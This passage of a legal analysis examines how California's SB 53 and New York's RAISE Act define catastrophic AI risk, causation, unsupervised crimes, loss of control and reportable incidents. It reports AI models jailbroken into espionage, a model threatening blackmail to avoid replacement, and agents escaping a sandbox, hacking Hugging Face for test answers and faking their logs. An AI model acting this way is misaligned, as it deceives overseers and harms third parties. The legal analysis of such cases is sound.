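The closest familiar standard in California is the "substantial factor" test for causation. *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997) concerned a metalworker who became ill after exposure to asbestos from many sources. The Supreme Court of California held that each of many exposures could be a substantial factor, and that a manufacturer could be liable even if nobody could determine its exact share. Under *Rutherford*, a contribution only has to be "more than negligible or theoretical". A state appeal court was still quoting that line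 in 2020, as shown in an excerpt published by the legal research company Alexi.

If courts read "materially contribute" the same way, a fairly small contribution would be enough. Suppose a cult's chemist cannot get one step of a nerve agent recipe to work, and a model solves the problem. The cult did most of the work, but the model's contribution was more than negligible. If the cult used the model only to find a van to rent, the contribution was probably negligible, and it was not expert-level help with a weapon.

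A harder question is whether the model's contribution has to make a difference, since the chemist might have solved the problem a day later without it. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the March 2024 draft of SB 1047 covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access" to the model. Neither enacted law has such a test, apart from the exclusion for publicly accessible information. A court could still apply one, because California's standard jury instructions include an optional sentence under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

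### The causal test New York dropped

RAISE originally had a stricter test for cases in which a person misused a model. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that passed in June 2025, harm by an "intervening human actor" did not count as resulting from the developer's activities unless all of the following were true:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm.
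- The person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities.
- Alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison gets the last condition backward, describing the harm as one the developer could not reasonably have prevented. It also presents the test as general, although the test applied only when a human inflicted the harm. If a model acted alone, the developer's use, storage or release of the model only had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm.

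The "probable consequence" condition could have excluded most terrorism, because almost nobody who uses a chatbot is a terrorist, and so an attack is rarely the probable consequence of releasing a chatbot. If "probable" means more likely than not, the 1% chance of 60 deaths doesn't qualify. Courts often read the phrase more loosely, to mean roughly what one would expect to happen, but a 1% chance fits that reading poorly too.

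Under the condition about prevention, a developer could also have argued that harm did not count if the model was so dangerous that no safeguard could have stopped people from misusing it. The attorney general would presumably have replied that not releasing the model was a safety protocol.

A strict causation test made more sense in the original bill, because a company facing a deployment ban and heavy penalties has a better claim to precise rules than one that only has to publish its risk assessments. The amendment removed both the test and the ban, so the law now requires less of developers but covers more kinds of misuse. In her signing memorandum, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", although it was more specific about causation than the amended law.

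### Other software and other people

Both laws exclude harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to it. This exclusion looks redundant, since the main definition already requires a material contribution. It is probably left over from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), where it was more useful. That bill also regulated copies of a model that someone had combined with other software, so developers wanted protection from whatever the other software did. The exclusion in that bill depended on whether the model had contributed to the other software's ability to cause the harm.

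The exclusion does not exempt AI agents, even though nearly all of them combine a model with other software. If a model directs ordinary hacking tools to shut down a hospital network, the model has contributed to the harm even though the tools do the damage. The exclusion applies when, for example, a factory uses a frontier model to write its maintenance reports and an unrelated control program releases toxic gas.

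New York's law also has a clause with no counterpart in SB 53. Under the amended text from the New York State Legislature, nothing in the law prevents a large frontier developer from asserting that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. The clause is almost unchanged from the first version of RAISE.

The clause gives companies limited protection. It preserves the argument that someone else caused the harm without guaranteeing that the argument will succeed, and most violations don't depend on who caused the harm. A company that hides an attack from the state cannot defend itself by saying that terrorists carried it out. A company could use the argument to dispute whether its own contribution was material, or to ask for a lower penalty. The clause may matter more if victims sue under ordinary accident law. They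 could use a company's published assessment of catastrophic risk as evidence that it had foreseen the harm, much as an earlier crash at the same spot helped the injured man in *Bigbee*. The company would then want to argue that someone else was to blame.

### What counts as one incident

Lawmakers considered several ways of counting related events together and then dropped them. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 covered damage from cyberattacks "in a single incident or over multiple related incidents", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The final text covered "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks". In July 2025, SB 53 still referred to "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the same committee. By September, only "a single incident" remained. The first version of RAISE had no single-incident rule.

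This history makes it harder to argue that a long series of related events is one incident, because courts often infer that a legislature deletes words to change the result.

Insurance law offers some guidance, because many policies set a limit or a deductible for each "occurrence". California courts tend to look for a common cause. In *EOTT Energy v. Storebrand* (1996), an appeal court held that hundreds of thefts of diesel fuel could count as one loss if they were part of one organized scheme. New York's highest court looks more at whether events were close in time and place, and in *Appalachian Insurance v. General Electric* (2007) it treated each worker's exposure to asbestos as a separate occurrence. If judges applied these approaches to AI, the same series of events could count as one incident in California and thousands in New York.

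A pandemic is the easiest case because all the deaths would follow from one release of the pathogen, even if millions of people died in a hundred countries over two years. Several releases on the same day would probably still be one incident, just as most people would call the sarin releases on five Tokyo trains one attack.

A worm, malware that copies itself from computer to computer, is also fairly easy to classify as a single incident if a model launches it once, because the damage has one origin even if the worm takes months to spread. The answer is less clear if the model keeps rewriting the worm to get past new defenses and launching it again, because each launch could be a separate cyberattack.

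Fraud is the most doubtful case. Suppose a gang uses thousands of copies of a model to defraud 30,000 people of $50,000 each, a total of $1.5 billion. The July wording would have covered this as a "scheme". Under the enacted wording, the state would have to argue that the whole campaign was one incident, and the company would reply that it was 30,000 thefts, each with its own victim and date. California's requirement to construe SB 53 liberally would help the state's case there, but the deletion of "scheme" would help the company in both California and New York.

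The state's argument is weaker if there is no gang. A flaw in training might lead copies of a model, working for unrelated businesses, to cheat customers independently over a year. One mistake by the developer would have caused all the losses, but the losses would look even less like a single incident.

### Whether separate harms should add up

The best argument for the single-incident rule is that almost any harm becomes large when enough people use a product. If a model with 500 million users cheated each of them out of $3, the total would be $1.5 billion. Without the rule, every popular model might count as a catastrophic risk, and regulators couldn't use the label to identify the especially dangerous ones.

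The single-incident rule also makes the law easier to administer. Both states require incident reports to include the date of the incident, and the reporting deadlines run from when the developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one has occurred. If the law counted cumulative losses instead, a developer would have to track thousands of small losses, decide which ones its model had materially contributed to, and notice when the total passed $1 billion. After a single large event, investigators can examine the logs and work out what the model did.

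Other incentives may also deal with smaller harms. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, argues that market forces reinforce legal liability for product accidents and small risks, but provide too little discipline for catastrophic accidents outside that category. Trout works for an AI insurance company and is arguing for insurance, not for this rule, but the reasoning suggests that a law with limited reach should focus on the largest events.

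However, "small" here includes an incident that kills 40 people. The market is also unlikely to correct harm that nobody recognizes as part of a pattern. Each victim of a scattered fraud sees one theft, and each police department sees a few. The developer may be the only party able to see that the same model was behind all of them, which is a good reason to require the developer to disclose that connection.

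Asbestos shows the danger of relying too much on single events. It killed a great many people through separate exposures, without a single disaster like Bhopal. Courts had to find a way to deal with this kind of harm, which led to *Rutherford*. AI models could cause harm in a similar way, since millions of copies can share the same flaw.

California's July 2025 wording was probably a better compromise. "Scheme, or course of conduct" would have counted the gang's $1.5 billion fraud without adding together every unrelated $3 loss, so a criminal could not have kept a billion-dollar theft outside the definition by stealing the money in installments. It would still have left some hard cases, including the training flaw with no gang behind it, and it would not have covered a slow loss of human control over society, which has no specific date to report.

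## Weapons assistance, cyberattacks and crimes without human supervision

Under SB 53 and RAISE, expert-level help with a CBRN weapon is listed conduct no matter how closely a person directs the model. But a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, is listed conduct only when no human is meaningfully supervising the model.

### Expert-level help with a weapon

Neither law defines "expert-level assistance". The term most naturally means help as good as a specialist could give, whoever receives it, so the weapons clause applies to trained users as well as beginners. People with some training may be a bigger worry than novices, who have been the focus of most public discussion. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that users with a basic university education in biology may gain more from a model than novices do, because they ask more precise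 questions and can judge the answers. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases that Anthropic disclosed that September, in which scientists had used its Claude chatbot for worrying biological research.

Models had probably reached expert level in some of the relevant knowledge by 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), from Newsom's working group, cites a result in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists.

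The weapons clause covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which leaves out ordinary explosives. The 1995 Oklahoma City truck bomb killed 168 people, more than three times the casualty threshold, but the clause would not apply if a model gave a bomber expert-level help with a similar attack. The state could argue that a person who knowingly gave the same help would be an accomplice to murder, which is on the list of crimes. But the crimes clause requires that no human was meaningfully supervising the model, and the bomber would have been prompting it throughout. SB 1047's catch-all for harms of comparable severity would probably have covered this case.

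The help must also be with the "creation or release" of the weapon. SB 1047 and the first version of RAISE had "creation or use". "Release" suits a gas or a germ better than a nuclear warhead, though a court would probably accept that detonating a warhead releases it. The phrase would be harder to apply to a model that only planned the theft of a finished weapon.

### How much models help non-experts

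Researchers measure how much a model helps people with uplift studies. They compare participants who can use the model with participants who have only the internet, and the difference in performance is the uplift. The internet-only group suits the two laws well because their exclusion for public information requires nearly the same comparison.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* summarizes a study that ran from June to August 2025, the largest of this kind in a physical laboratory. Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal lab experience and gave them eight weeks to complete molecular biology tasks that together served as a proxy for making a virus from scratch. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

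The models made no clear difference to the main result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the formal paper on the trial, reports that 5.2% of the group with models completed the workflow, against 6.6% of the group without. Those percentages work out to four people and five people, so few that the trial could have missed a large effect. Even if ten people with models had finished, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Active Site reports that the group with models did better on 16 of 17 smaller measures, which suggests that the models helped somewhat.

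One common explanation for the weak result was that lab work depends on tacit knowledge, or skill that people acquire only through practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' transcripts and found that the models also often gave wrong advice. Models now give more accurate advice, so a company that cited the trial today as evidence that its biological risk was immaterial would be relying on results from older models.

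Models already helped novices a great deal on purely computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices worked through eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert results. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which means that the novices were not using them as effectively as they could have. Nearly 90% of the participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

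Most other studies with human participants are too small to support firm conclusions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier trials with 30, 10 and 8 participants, none of which found a statistically significant effect. It reports that Zhang's study had 57 novices.

These studies address different parts of the definition. Zhang's result is good evidence that models give expert-level assistance, at least on paper. The laboratory trial tests whether that assistance would get anyone closer to a working weapon, which affects whether the risk of mass casualties is material. A company needs both kinds of evidence, but laboratory trials are much slower and more expensive, and the models tested are usually obsolete by the time a trial ends.

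### Information that is already public

Neither law counts a risk as catastrophic if it comes from information that people can already find, in substantially similar form, from a source "other than a foundation model". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection connects the definition as a whole to marginal risk, which Bommasani and colleagues had recommended. For example, a model adds very little risk by repeating a dangerous paragraph that is already in a library book.

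The exclusion is older than the working group's reasoning for it. The final text of SB 1047, which AGORA reproduces, already excluded harm from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources. Lawmakers added a similar exclusion to SB 53 between July and September 2025, as one of the changes meant to satisfy opponents.

How much the exclusion covers depends on the words "substantially similar form". If a model explains what a nerve agent does to the body, the exclusion applies, because any encyclopedia explains the same thing. But if a model collects facts from 40 scientific papers, fills in what the papers leave out, and corrects the user's mistakes, nobody could have found that information in a similar form, even if every fact is public. The committee's analysis draws the same distinction between a search engine, which can lead a person to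 information about deadly pathogens, and a frontier model, which can combine that information and guide the person through using it.

The exclusion for publicly accessible information is broader than SB 1047's in one respect, because it omits the words "reasonably" and "ordinary person". A company could argue that a thesis in a single university library is publicly accessible, even though hardly anyone would find it. But the exclusion covers only information. If a model acting as an agent orders supplies or operates laboratory equipment, the developer can't rely on the exclusion just because the same steps have been published.

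Without the words "other than a foundation model", two companies could release equally dangerous models in the same week, and each could argue that its own model added nothing because the other's was available. The equivalent wording in SB 1047 was weaker because it ruled out only a "covered model" as a source. That bill covered only very large models, so a developer could still have cited a smaller one. The definition of a foundation model in SB 53 and RAISE has no minimum size.

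Companies do make this comparison. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices tried to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Some used an early version of Reflection's model, Beam, and others used Kimi K3, another developer's model. Graders checked each plan for 14 elements it would need to succeed in a laboratory. Reflection used the trial as one input in judging how much biological risk Beam adds, and acknowledged that the results were not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans.

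Under the exclusion, a finding that Beam helped no more than Kimi K3 would not help the developer, because Kimi K3 is also a foundation model. But the comparison might still matter under another part of the definition, which requires the developer to "materially contribute" to the harm. A company could argue that its contribution is not material if a terrorist could have downloaded an equally good model from someone else. A court should probably reject this argument because it would bring back the excuse that lawmakers had just removed, but neither law explicitly rules it out.

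Another gap seems harder to close. If someone posts a model's answer on a public website, the website is arguably a source other than a foundation model, even though a model wrote the answer. Dangerous information produced by one year's models could then count as publicly available, which would excuse the next year's models for producing it. Courts could avoid this by looking at where the information originated, but it is often impossible to tell whether a person or a model wrote a web page.

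Companies have a reasonable point about marginal risk, since keeping a dangerous model off the market protects fewer people if another is already free to download. But if every developer compares its model only with a rival's latest, the total risk can rise a long way in small steps that each look harmless. Comparing each model with a world without foundation models prevents this, though it also means a company may have to report a risk that it can no longer do much about.

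### How cyberattacks came to need an unsupervised model

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 draft of SB 53 covered any model able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with no condition about human supervision. By September, the bill no longer included "assist in", and a condition about human supervision that had applied only to crimes also covered cyberattacks.

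| Text | Cyberattacks | Crimes | Human involvement allowed in the crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text, 2024 | Attacks on critical infrastructure that a model conducts or gives precise instructions for | Any Penal Code crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | "Limited" oversight, intervention or supervision |
| RAISE, as first passed, June 2025 | Only those that are also penal-law crimes | Any penal-law crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | No meaningful intervention |
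| SB 53, July 2025 | Any that a model conducts or assists in | Extortion, theft, and any serious or violent felony | "Limited" intervention |
| SB 53 and RAISE, as enacted | Those with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | Murder, assault, extortion and theft | No meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision |

The enacted test is the hardest of these to meet because it excludes conduct with any meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. The "limited" wording could cover conduct under some human direction.

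The committee's September analysis gives no specific reason for the change, only a general remark that lawmakers had narrowed several definitions. It still includes the old justification that a large cyberattack once required a skilled computer scientist, but a frontier model can now write the malware. This is a reason to cover models that help human hackers, which the bill no longer did.

The definition covers a case in which a criminal asks a model how to make a pathogen, follows its instructions and kills 200 people. It probably doesn't cover a case in which another criminal asks the same model how to break into a power company, reads what the model finds, chooses every next step, and destroys $1.5 billion worth of equipment. In both cases, the criminal relies on the model for expertise they don't have and makes all the decisions.

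There are some decent reasons to treat cyberattacks differently from weapons. Frontier models sell largely because they write software, and attackers and defenders often need the same help. Almost any coding assistance might contribute to an attack, so a clause covering assistance with cyberattacks could have applied to nearly every model. Hackers also had powerful automated tools long before language models. And when a person directs an attack, there is someone to prosecute, but when a model acts alone, it may be unclear who is responsible.

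None of these reasons is fully convincing. The harm threshold excludes nearly all ordinary coding help, since few cyberattacks cause $1 billion in property damage. Biologists, too, need many of the skills a terrorist would want. Lawmakers covered models that help terrorists, even though terrorists can be prosecuted too.

In practice, the exclusion of attacks directed by a person matters less before a disaster than after one. A developer assessing a new model has to consider whether it might carry out a billion-dollar attack unsupervised. A model that can do this under a hacker's supervision can often do it alone, so the developer will usually need to assess much the same abilities as if supervised attacks were covered. After a real attack, if a person was directing the model, the harm did not come from a catastrophic risk, and the developer doesn't have to report it as such.

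### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the attempts succeeded. The hackers got Claude to cooperate by telling it that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security company. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, from finding weaknesses to sorting the stolen data, at a pace no human team could match. People stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion.

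SB 53 was not yet in force, and the campaign would not have met the harm threshold on the known facts. The hackers wanted to copy secrets, and nobody has reported deaths or $1 billion in lost property. But the campaign is the best real-world test of what "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" means. Suppose the same group had run the same operation in 2026 to wipe the computers of several banks in a single attack, causing $2 billion in damage.

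Anthropic would have a strong argument that the attack fell outside the definition. The human operators chose the targets, approved the move from scouting a network to attacking it, and decided what to take. They made few decisions, but these were the most important ones, so the operators arguably remained in command of the attack.

The state's best reply would be to treat each stretch of work between approvals as separate conduct. During those stretches, the model found weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them with nobody checking its work. On this reading, the model may have carried out a cyberattack without meaningful supervision, even though people were in charge of the campaign. The reading is possible but would be risky to rely on in court, because the hackers approved the most damaging step and a judge would probably start from there.

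Supervision by the criminals themselves seems to count under both laws. Neither statute requires a supervisor to try to keep the model within the law, and the ordinary meaning of supervision includes a gang leader supervising a robbery. A court could still read that requirement into the word "meaningful", since people usually want humans to oversee AI in order to prevent harm, and these humans were there to cause it.

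A wave of smaller attacks would mostly fall outside the definition for other reasons too. Suppose hundreds of criminal groups used cheap open models to break into 20,000 businesses over a few months, at a total cost of $5 billion. Some of those models might be too small to count as frontier models.

Even if a model qualified, thousands of separate break-ins would not count as a single incident, whatever their total cost. The supervision test would also exclude attacks in which a person picked each victim and watched the results. AI could therefore make cybercrime much worse across a whole country without causing any event that either law classes as the result of a catastrophic risk.

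### Which crimes are on the list

The list of four crimes covers most fraud through "theft by false pretense", but it is much shorter than the list in the first version of RAISE. Under that version, published by the New York State Senate, unsupervised conduct could count if it matched any crime in the penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, including arson, kidnapping, manslaughter, computer tampering and the deliberate destruction of property. That version also expressly included soliciting or aiding such crimes.

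The deliberate destruction of property is probably the most important omission. Suppose an oil company puts a model in charge of a refinery, and the model deliberately causes an explosion that does $2 billion in damage but hurts nobody. This isn't murder or assault, and the model hasn't taken anything. It may not be a cyberattack either, because the company had given the model the controls it used. Under the first version of RAISE, the explosion would have been a critical harm if the same conduct by a human would have been arson or criminal mischief. Under the enacted laws, the state would have to show that the model had evaded its developer's or user's control.

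The amendment similarly changes how New York's law treats the hospital overdose described earlier. A doctor whose gross carelessness kills patients can be guilty of criminally negligent homicide in New York, so a model making the same errors unsupervised could have met the original conduct test. Sixty deaths would have been too few, because the original version required 100 people killed or seriously injured. At 100 deaths, the overdose would have been a critical harm under that version, but under the amended law it is a catastrophic risk only if the model's conduct amounts to murder or assault.

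The July 2025 draft of SB 53 was in between. It used the term "serious or violent felony", an established category in California law that includes arson, kidnapping and setting off a bomb. The September list dropped all three of these crimes.

Extortion has a less obvious gap. In New York, it means using threats to get property. Using threats to make someone do something else, such as leave a machine running, is a separate crime called coercion, which is not on the list. The committee's analysis mentions an experiment in which a Claude model, on learning that it would soon be replaced, indicated that it would blackmail the engineer responsible. A threat like that would be coercion in New York, even though the clause seems meant to cover such threats when made on a scale that leads to deaths. California's definition of extortion extends to anything of value, so a prosecutor there would have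 a better argument.

The four words have slightly different meanings in the two states, even though New York copied them from California. Assault in California requires someone to know the facts that make injury likely, and recklessness is not enough, whereas in New York recklessly injuring someone is assault. The New York law may therefore cover some reckless accidents that the California law doesn't, perhaps including a version of the hospital case in which the model had recognized that its doses were dangerous and went ahead anyway. New York also has no general crime called theft, because its code uses the term larceny. A court would presumably treat the two terms as equivalent, but the mismatch suggests that nobody checked the list closely against New York's criminal law.

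Legislators may have preferred a short list of crimes because companies can assess it more easily than the whole penal code, and Hochul had objected that the original bill was not specific enough. But the harm threshold would have excluded most crimes anyway, since offenses such as trespassing do not cause $1 billion in damage.

### Whether a model can intend a crime

All four crimes usually require a particular state of mind. A person who walks off with someone else's suitcase by mistake has not stolen it. Murder normally requires intent to kill or something close to it, such as doing something despite knowing it is likely to kill. It is far from clear that an AI model has states of mind in this sense.

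Drafters anticipated the problem, since the clause applies to conduct that would be a crime "if the conduct had been committed by a human". A commenter on *rtfb the raise act*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the first New York bill, read similar wording there as rejecting the argument that AI systems can't commit crimes because they have no mental states. That seems right on that point, because courts try hard to avoid readings that make part of a statute useless. If a court held that the clause required real human-like intent, and that no model had any, the words about crimes would never apply to anything.

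But imagining a human in the model's place doesn't settle what that human intended. Suppose a model that manages a bank's payments sends $1.2 billion to the wrong accounts. A human who did this would be a thief if they did it on purpose, but only incompetent if they had misread a column of numbers. The outward conduct is the same in both cases, so the test can't depend on it alone.

A workable approach is to infer a model's purpose from what it did, as juries do with human defendants, whose minds they can't see into. Modern models often write out their reasoning before they act, and an agent leaves a record of the commands it ran. If the payments model opened accounts under false names, moved the money through them and deleted the logs, a human who did the same would be stealing. If it made one transfer and then flagged the total as odd, the transfer looks like a mistake.

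One difficulty with this approach is that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its behavior, and the model may have learned to leave anything suspicious out of it. Another is that training can produce behavior that looks purposeful without anything like a plan. A developer defending itself would stress these points, even if its own safety reports relied on the same written reasoning to show that the model was harmless.

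The puzzle doesn't affect cyberattacks in the same way, because the definition lists them separately and doesn't require them to be crimes. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, omits this distinction when it summarizes the clause as "autonomous criminal activity such as cyberattacks". The distinction could matter in cases like those in 2026, when Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests after being told that the targets were simulated. A human who sincerely believed that might not be guilty of a crime, but the models' actions were arguably still a cyberattack.

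### More autonomy, and supervision in name only

As people leave models to work alone for longer, more of what the models do will fall within the clause, even if the law doesn't change. The hackers of 2025 made several decisions in each intrusion. If a later hacker just tells a model to rob a bank and doesn't check on it for a week, the state will find it much easier to prove a lack of supervision, because giving an order at the start is not supervising what follows, at least in ordinary language.

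The phrase "no meaningful human oversight" is a strength of the definition because it will apply to more attacks as the technology improves, whereas a list of particular hacking techniques would be out of date within months. However, if two attacks are equally destructive, the one the criminal supervises closely is less likely to count, even though an attacker who checks every step may well do more damage.

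The word "meaningful" should stop people from avoiding the clause through nominal supervision. Suppose a model attacking a network takes two actions a second for eight hours, and a person has to approve each of the 57,600 actions. At five seconds each, the person could review only 5,760 in that time, or a tenth of them. If the person approved them all by holding down a key, a court could easily find that the supervision was not meaningful.

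Most cases will be less clear. A person might review a summary every hour but lack the technical knowledge to understand it, or understand it but be unable to stop the model quickly. Neither law has a test for these cases. A sensible court would probably consider whether the person could see what the model was doing, understand it and stop it in time. Supervision by a second AI model would not count, since the clause requires a human.

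The same uncertainty affects how developers assess risk before release. A developer could conclude that unsupervised attacks are not a material risk because its agent asks for approval before each sensitive action. That would be reasonable if users kept the approvals on, but many coding agents let users turn them off, and people do so because constant approvals are tedious. A developer that knows this can foresee unsupervised use, even if its terms of service forbid it.

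## Loss of control and the incidents that must be reported

The last conduct listed is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". It has no conditions about weapons, crimes or human supervision, so it could cover disasters that the other items don't, such as the refinery explosion if the model had first escaped its operators' control.

### What counts as evading control

Neither law defines "evading" or "control". Suppose an engineer tells a model not to touch the company's payroll system, and it guesses a password and gets in anyway. The model has disobeyed an instruction and passed a technical barrier, but the engineer can still switch it off. It has evaded control if control means obedience or containment, but not if control means the power to stop the model. The definition matters because models ignore instructions fairly often, while developers rarely lose the power to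 stop them.

Companies don't seem to have a settled answer either. John Lindsay of OpenAI told a California Assembly hearing on 10 August 2026 that loss of control has both technical and legal meanings, and that OpenAI considers whether the model was pursuing the objective it was given and whether people could contain its actions (transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). The first factor favors developers, because a model that breaks into a stranger's servers to finish its assigned task is still pursuing its objective, though few people would call it under control.

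"Evading" also suggests a purpose. A model that hides a copy of itself before a shutdown has probably evaded control, but one that keeps running because someone lost the password to its server probably has not. A court would have the same difficulty judging a machine's intentions as it would with murder and theft, but this clause has no instruction to imagine a human in the model's place.

The words "developer or user" also create a problem because criminals often get a model to ignore its developer's safeguards, as the hackers did in the 2025 espionage campaign. The state could argue that such a model evades its developer's control even while it follows the criminal's instructions, which would bring closely supervised cyberattacks back into the definition. The company would reply that the criminal, not the model, evaded the developer's control. The company's reading is probably better. Nearly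 every criminal who uses a commercial model has to get past its safeguards first, so on the state's reading the condition about human supervision would exclude almost nothing.

Evasion counts as a catastrophic risk only if it creates a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause harm above the threshold. If the worst a model could foreseeably do after escaping to an outside server is run up a $10,000 bill, the risk is not catastrophic. If a model could carry out a billion-dollar attack, its escape could be a catastrophic risk before anyone was harmed. But the developer might not have to report the escape to the state, because a separate list determines which events it must report.

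### The four critical safety incidents

Both laws call the reportable events "critical safety incidents." AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the amended RAISE text from the New York State Legislature define them in the same words.

| Incident | Harm required | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration (removal) of model weights | Death or bodily injury | None |
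| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | "Harm", with no amount given | The risk must meet the definition of catastrophic risk |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | None |
| A model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None | Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

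A developer must report a loss of control that causes bodily injury to even one person, such as a broken leg. That category doesn't cover a loss of control that destroys $900 million of equipment but hurts nobody. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, got this slightly wrong at the August hearing when she said that loss of control under SB 53 requires a foreseeable 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. That is the test for catastrophic risk.

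The laws don't define "loss of control" either, so whether the hospital case from the first section is a reportable incident could depend on how the term is read. A plain dosing error doesn't fit the usual technical sense very well. But in everyday speech, the hospital lost control of a faulty system that it failed to stop in time. On that reading, the developer would have to report the 60 deaths even though the risk of them never counted as catastrophic.

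The category for materialized risks has a similar ambiguity. Suppose a developer's risk assessment identifies a catastrophic risk that its model will attack power companies unsupervised, and the model later does so but causes only $200 million in damage. On a strict reading, the catastrophic risk hasn't materialized, because the harm is below $1 billion. On a looser reading, the event the developer feared has happened, and any resulting harm is reportable. The strict reading seems more natural, but the wording gives the looser one some support, because lawmakers specified the type of harm in the categories for model weights and loss of control but not in this one.

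The category for model weights isn't limited to theft by humans, so it could apply to a model that copies its own weights to an outside server. However, it applies only if someone dies or is injured as a result. If the model copied its weights openly and nobody was hurt, the developer might therefore not have to report the incident to the state. If the model hid the copying from its developer, the deception category might apply.

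Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed some of these categories to events that had caused actual harm. The bill had been "substantially amended" between July and September 2025, when the privacy committee took it up again, according to Bauer-Kahan in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

The whistleblower rules in California's Labor Code contain a wider version of the list of critical safety incidents. It covers foundation models of any size, and it includes unauthorized access to model weights that leads to property loss, even if nobody is hurt. Since the weights may themselves be property, stealing them could be enough. This version determines which employees the rules protect, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. It doesn't require anyone to report them. *California AI Law Created Illusion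 of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility for this protection. An engineer with no safety duties who notices a problem has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

### When the clock starts

California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, so a company could argue that the 15 days don't start until its investigation shows that the event qualifies. New York's 72-hour deadline can also run from when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay its report by never reaching a formal conclusion.

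The California Assembly's September 2025 committee analysis gives the deadline as 15 days from the incident itself. That would be much stricter than the enacted text, since companies sometimes discover these incidents months later.

The 24-hour deadline for imminent danger applies only when an event that already counts as a critical safety incident threatens to kill or badly hurt someone soon. Most of the listed types of incident count only after someone has been harmed. If a model escaped into a hospital's network and was about to shut down the ventilators, neither law would clearly require the developer to warn anyone until the first patient was hurt, unless the model had also deceived the developer.

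### The Hugging Face break-in

California officials have publicly given a view on only one incident, which involved OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an isolated environment, with their usual safety filters switched off. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in an internal service and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for the August hearing, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

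At the hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law isn't meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. State Senator Wiener told the site that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

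Snow's answer was clearly right about three of the categories. Nobody stole model weights, nobody was hurt, and no one has suggested that the damage came near $1 billion. The answer is less clearly right about the deception category. In late August, two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation of the incident. According to Mission Local, they found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a hidden message board, that 700 of them had joined the attack, and that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

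Faking logs sounds very much like using deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's monitoring. The exemption for safety evaluations covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. KQED's article, however, treats the whole episode as exempt because it happened during a safety evaluation.

The state and OpenAI would then argue over whether the deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The state could point out that hundreds of agents had attacked a real company without anyone directing them, and that the logs meant to reveal such behavior were partly false. OpenAI would reply that it had switched off the filters for the test, and Lindsay testified that the conditions didn't represent normal use of its models. But the definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development as well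 as its deployment, which weakens that reply.

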